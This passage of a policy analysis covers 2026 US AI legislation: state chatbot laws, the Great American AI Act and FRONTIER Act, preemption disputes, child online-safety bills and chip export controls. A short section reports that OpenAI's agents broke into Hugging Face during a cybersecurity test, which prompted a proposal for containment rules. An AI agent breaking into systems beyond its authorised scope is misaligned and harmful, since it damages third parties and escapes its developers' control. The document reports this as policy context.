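Public demand explains more. Parents can understand a lawsuit over a child's death, and households notice their electricity bills, so legislators in either party could take up these subjects without first explaining what a frontier model is. Dozens of cities paused data center construction, and at least seven governors, three of them Republicans, had taken executive action on data centers by mid-June. Frontier bills may still have received as much attention as they would have in a year without chatbot bills, since greater demand for chatbot laws doesn't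 mean that anyone lost interest in frontier AI.

Simple bills also tend to do better. Of the 144 AI laws that MultiState counted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 imposed no requirements on anyone, and 22 covered only the government's own use of AI. Only the remaining 28 placed specific requirements on private developers or on businesses that use AI. A short chatbot law about disclosure and self-harm fits this pattern better than Colorado's original act did. SB 315 is an exception, because it had almost no opponents in the legislature even though it is not simple.

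The Illinois bill had the advantage of a text that other states had already adopted. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that legislators "often borrow or mimic" bills from elsewhere, which saves them drafting time and makes objections easier to predict. Most of the chatbot laws spread this way. Massachusetts legislators also had a bill that reproduced the California text on frontier models, so copying can't explain why chatbot laws spread to so many more states. Copying seems to speed up the process once legislators want to act. Public demand, combined with a ready text to copy, probably best explains what passed in 2026.

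### What would show real displacement

The counts that MultiState, NYU, Engine and IAPP publish don't measure displacement. To measure it, a researcher could check whether legislators who sponsored frontier or discrimination bills in 2025 switched to chatbots in 2026, and ask them why. If a committee heard 40 bills each year and the number about chatbots rose from two to twelve, it heard ten fewer bills on other subjects. Its calendars would show whether the drop was in other AI bills or in bills unrelated to AI.

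Comparing states would help show whether chatbots displaced frontier AI or legislators' priorities changed more generally. If chatbots take time from frontier AI, frontier bills should do worse where one committee handles both subjects than where separate committees do, even if the public cares equally about chatbots. Illinois would be a good place to begin because its Senate has a committee for AI and social media, which heard testimony on SB 315. Arizona has created a House committee on AI and innovation, so its records could show whether a dedicated committee gives more AI bills a hearing or mainly sends more of them to compete for the same floor time.

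## Congress in 2026: rival AI bills and a short calendar

While states were passing chatbot and data center laws, Congress resumed its unresolved 2025 debate over what federal rules should accompany any limit on state ones. It had until the end of the year to decide, with a midterm election on November 3.

### From a White House framework to a 269-page draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that President Trump had ordered his advisers in December to prepare. It recommended that Congress override state laws on AI development, leave child-protection laws to the states, and rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new regulator. The framework contained no bill, so Congress still had to write the federal rules.

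Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4 they and four other members, two from each party, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to support the bill. Obernolte already had a proposal ready when Mythos drew attention to the problem, as Kingdon would advise.

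The draft would apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), they would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and admit outside auditors, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per day for violations. Parts of the text copy California's SB 53 almost word for word.

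The bigger change from state law is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would get $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and write rules for them. Under the Illinois law, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to set standards for the audits. Bullock expects those auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Federal licensing could prevent that if the Commerce Department chose to use it that way, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety.

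The draft also had gaps. A developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might not have to act on the auditor's findings. The draft would protect employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported something dangerous but legal. Trahan's office signaled it might fix both.

The 45 sections covered much more than frontier models, including AI education in schools, labor-market data and a ten-year extension of a law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Adding subjects gives more members a reason to support a bill, but it can bring in more committees and their existing disputes. The cybersecurity extension was already stalled, partly because of objections to the agency involved.

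### The fight over three years of preemption

For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

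Nobody knows how much further the bill's preemption would reach. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would have no precedent to follow. Bullock thinks a court would probably override more than the three frontier laws. He believes most of the AI safety community and some of the bill's other opponents, such as child-safety advocates, would have supported the bill or stayed neutral if the sponsors had clearly limited preemption to those three laws.

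Most of the first reactions were about preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify overriding the states. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

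Safety groups were therefore campaigning against the most developed federal safety bill Congress had seen. They had a defensible reason, because states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal system would depend on rules that a reluctant department had not yet written. Bullock, who calls the draft the best federal framework so far, still judged that it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption. But the dispute took up much of the attention that the draft's auditing and reporting rules might otherwise have received.

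### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the June draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill requiring audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Its sponsors also changed the test for coverage, which now depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That test could cover companies that spend heavily before they sell anything, most of which New York's final text misses.

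By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The main proposals differed widely.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | State laws | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety frameworks, licensed auditors and incident reports for large developers | Overrides rules on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 4 |
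| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan | Similar duties, in tiers based on a developer's size | Sets uniform national standards | Introduced July 23 |
| White House package | White House, Senator Marsha Blackburn | Three online-safety measures in exchange for preemption | Blocks state AI regulation for three years | Negotiations, June |
| KIDS Act | Representatives Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone | Policies against harms to children online; parental controls, including for chatbots | Allows stricter state laws | Passed the House, June 29 |
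| Chip export bills | Senators Jim Banks, Dave McCormick and Elizabeth Warren | Limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Not at issue, since exports are a federal matter | Leaders agreed to add them to the defense bill, December |

### The Hugging Face break-in as a focusing event

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." By Birkland's criteria, the incident should have helped the safety campaign, because it was easy to tell whose system was responsible and organized groups already had a bill to promote. But the harm was less clear to the public because the victim was a company most voters had never heard of.

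| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Committee work | A House subcommittee's roundtable turns to existential risk | A Senate committee approves four child-safety bills; one House member asks for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act |
| Frontier bills | Discussion draft released | FRONTIER Act introduced; a proposal to add rules on containing AI systems |
| House floor | KIDS Act passes | A bill on data centers' electricity costs passes |
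| Statements | Trahan cites Mythos; safety groups attack preemption | Some House Democrats ask to delay the recess until AI safeguards pass |

The most direct response came from Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported on August 24 that Subramanyam wanted to add rules to the act on containment, which means keeping an AI system inside the computers where its developer is testing it. The break-in had little influence on the rest of the act, since its main duties were already in the June draft.

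In mid-September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick way to do it. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. It is hard to say how much the July break-in contributed to this. Mythos had already alarmed officials in April, and in June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the break-in probably added to existing concern more than it created new concern.

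### Why there was no law before November

The calendar was the simplest obstacle to the FRONTIER Act. The bill was introduced about eight weeks before the House expected to recess, around September 18, and the usual August break took up much of that time. It needed a markup, a House vote, and a Senate willing to take it up. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

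Yet the House did find time for one bill prompted by AI. On September 16 it passed a measure that would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, though regulators could still reject the idea. Such a bill takes much less negotiation than one that creates a licensing system for auditors and determines which state laws remain in force.

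Congress has moved fast on technology when its leaders agreed, as with the TikTok bill in 2024. Bullock noted in July 2026 that neither Obernolte nor Trahan seemed to have the support of their own party's leaders, and both were relatively junior. Preemption was still unresolved. Another two weeks in session would have given House members time to negotiate, but they had no finished agreement to vote on.

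The approaching election may also have made a deal harder. Democrats who expected to win the House could hope for better terms in January, while Republicans had reason to settle earlier. Not all Democrats preferred to wait, since some in the House wanted to delay the recess. Trump's June order may have reduced the pressure on Congress too. It had already set up voluntary testing of new models, so a member who worried about the next Mythos could believe that somebody was dealing with it.

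### Trading preemption for children's online safety

The White House tried to work around the short calendar by combining several unresolved disputes into one deal. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, described the offer on June 10. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people, and a federal age-verification requirement. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

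Blackburn was the right person to ask because she had withdrawn in 2025 from a compromise on the moratorium that exempted state laws on children's safety and people's likenesses, and the new offer would give her federal laws on both subjects. A package like this can save floor time and give each side something it has failed to pass alone, but it also draws opponents of each part. Free-speech groups objected to the online-safety measures, and anyone defending state AI laws had reason to object to the rest.

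The House made the trade harder by moving its own child-safety bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the KIDS Act in March with only Republican votes, after combining 12 bills into one. In June the committee's chair, Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Pallone, reached a compromise on privacy and state laws, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The new version, which Pallone called "a floor, not the ceiling," limited state laws less than the original and let states pass stricter ones.

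Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House passed the bill 267 to 117 on June 29. The House used a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. It would make platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Senators who supported KOSA thought this was too weak and wanted a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent harms to children that also include eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Free-speech groups warned that the House bill would give officials too much power over online speech and push platforms to check users' ages.

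Richard Blumenthal, one of KOSA's leading supporters, called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before it passed, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The committee advanced three other measures the same day, including protections against AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

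Child safety had therefore advanced further than frontier AI in both chambers, but the chambers had approved different bills. The August committee vote remains the latest firm sign of progress, and the trade with the White House appears not to have gone beyond negotiation. The KIDS Act also weakened the case for that trade. Once the House had passed child-safety rules that left states free to go further, supporters had less reason to give up state AI laws to get them.

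The KIDS Act may not have crowded out the FRONTIER Act, since it passed more than three weeks before Obernolte introduced that bill. Guthrie's committee handles both children's online safety and AI preemption, and it clearly spent time on the KIDS Act that it could have spent on a frontier bill. Without the KIDS Act, though, Guthrie might have returned to broader preemption, which he had promised to pursue after the 2025 defeat.

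### Chip controls in the defense bill

Congress returned after the election for a lame-duck session, the last weeks in which departing members can still vote. Its leaders spent much of the floor time on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* lists five recorded Senate votes on the bill, which passed the Senate on November 19 and the House, by 249 to 176, on December 1. Trump signed it two days later. The House still had time for bills that hardly anyone opposed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of Bills for the Week of Dec. 7, 2026* (2026), an early list, includes bills on a veterans' medical center and on pilots' mental health, which leaders planned to pass under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote.

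Sponsors of limits on chip exports faced powerful opponents, so they pursued the limits through the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move in July, along with China's objections. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Senior members still had to negotiate a final text.

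The package has three parts, which Faisal (2026) describes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, citing Bloomberg:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
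- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Banks complained to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a televised hearing on December 3 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill. This time the sponsors had support from both parties and the consent they needed from committee chairs. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to agree, shortly before the hearing began.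 Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling his support a "significant endorsement."

The industry's supporters argued against such additions to the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, warned that the controls would harm American chip companies. Another objection, also raised against the 2025 moratorium, is procedural: members cannot vote on the limits separately. By December, though, the chip measures had received more public scrutiny than the moratorium had when the House passed it. A House committee had approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March.

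A bill can receive scrutiny in committee and still not work. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training who read the committee's version, points out that the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms. The department could choose periodic inspections, and a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips. Negotiators could still fix these details in private.

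As of December 4, leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the bill, but neither chamber had voted on it. Bloomberg expected the text within days. If the bill passes as planned, the most important AI law that Congress makes in 2026 will regulate who may buy the hardware, without putting new duties on the companies that train frontier models. That fits the emphasis on national security in earlier House hearings on AI.

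### What Democratic control will change in January

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, set the floor schedule and decide what to investigate. The senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair, which would give Senate Commerce to Maria Cantwell, House Energy and Commerce to Pallone and Senate Banking to Warren. Cantwell led the Democratic opposition to the 2025 moratorium, and Pallone insisted on letting states go beyond the KIDS Act, so a broad preemption clause would face two skeptical chairs before it reached a vote.

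Cantwell and Pallone also disagree about the KIDS Act, which Pallone negotiated and Cantwell has opposed, so Democratic control will not by itself settle the duty-of-care dispute. Obernolte will lose the chair of the House research and technology subcommittee, and any new version of the FRONTIER Act will probably need a Democrat to lead it.

Congressional oversight is likely to change faster than the law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee can demand documents without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. One likely target is the federal testing framework for new models, whose details the administration was still withholding in early November. Officials can resist a subpoena in court for months, but companies usually have more reason to cooperate. Investigations take time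 from the members and staff who would write an AI bill, although a good investigation can supply facts the bill needs.

In 2024, Schumer's working group noted that AI fits no single committee. A proposed Senate committee on AI would address that problem. If it could approve bills, sponsors might need to persuade one chair instead of several. A committee that could only hold hearings would resemble the 2023 Insight Forums, though with better records. The committees that now share the subject are unlikely to give up jurisdiction willingly, and opponents could filibuster the resolution needed to create the new one.

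### What will stay the same

Ending debate in the Senate will still take 60 votes, so Democrats will need Republican support for any contested AI bill. Reconciliation would help little because the Byrd rule would exclude most safety requirements. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and he asked for preemption in his March framework, so he may demand some of it in return for signing a federal safety law.

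Congress could still reach a narrow deal in which federal rules on audits and incident reports replace the three state frontier laws. Bullock thought most safety groups could accept something close to this. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. After the election, Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature.

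AI will have to compete for time with the economy, health care and the war with Iran, all of which mattered more to voters. Congress must also fund the government and write another defense bill, and the Senate must deal with nominations. Every bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire. This applies to the FRONTIER Act, the KIDS Act, KOSA and the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer.
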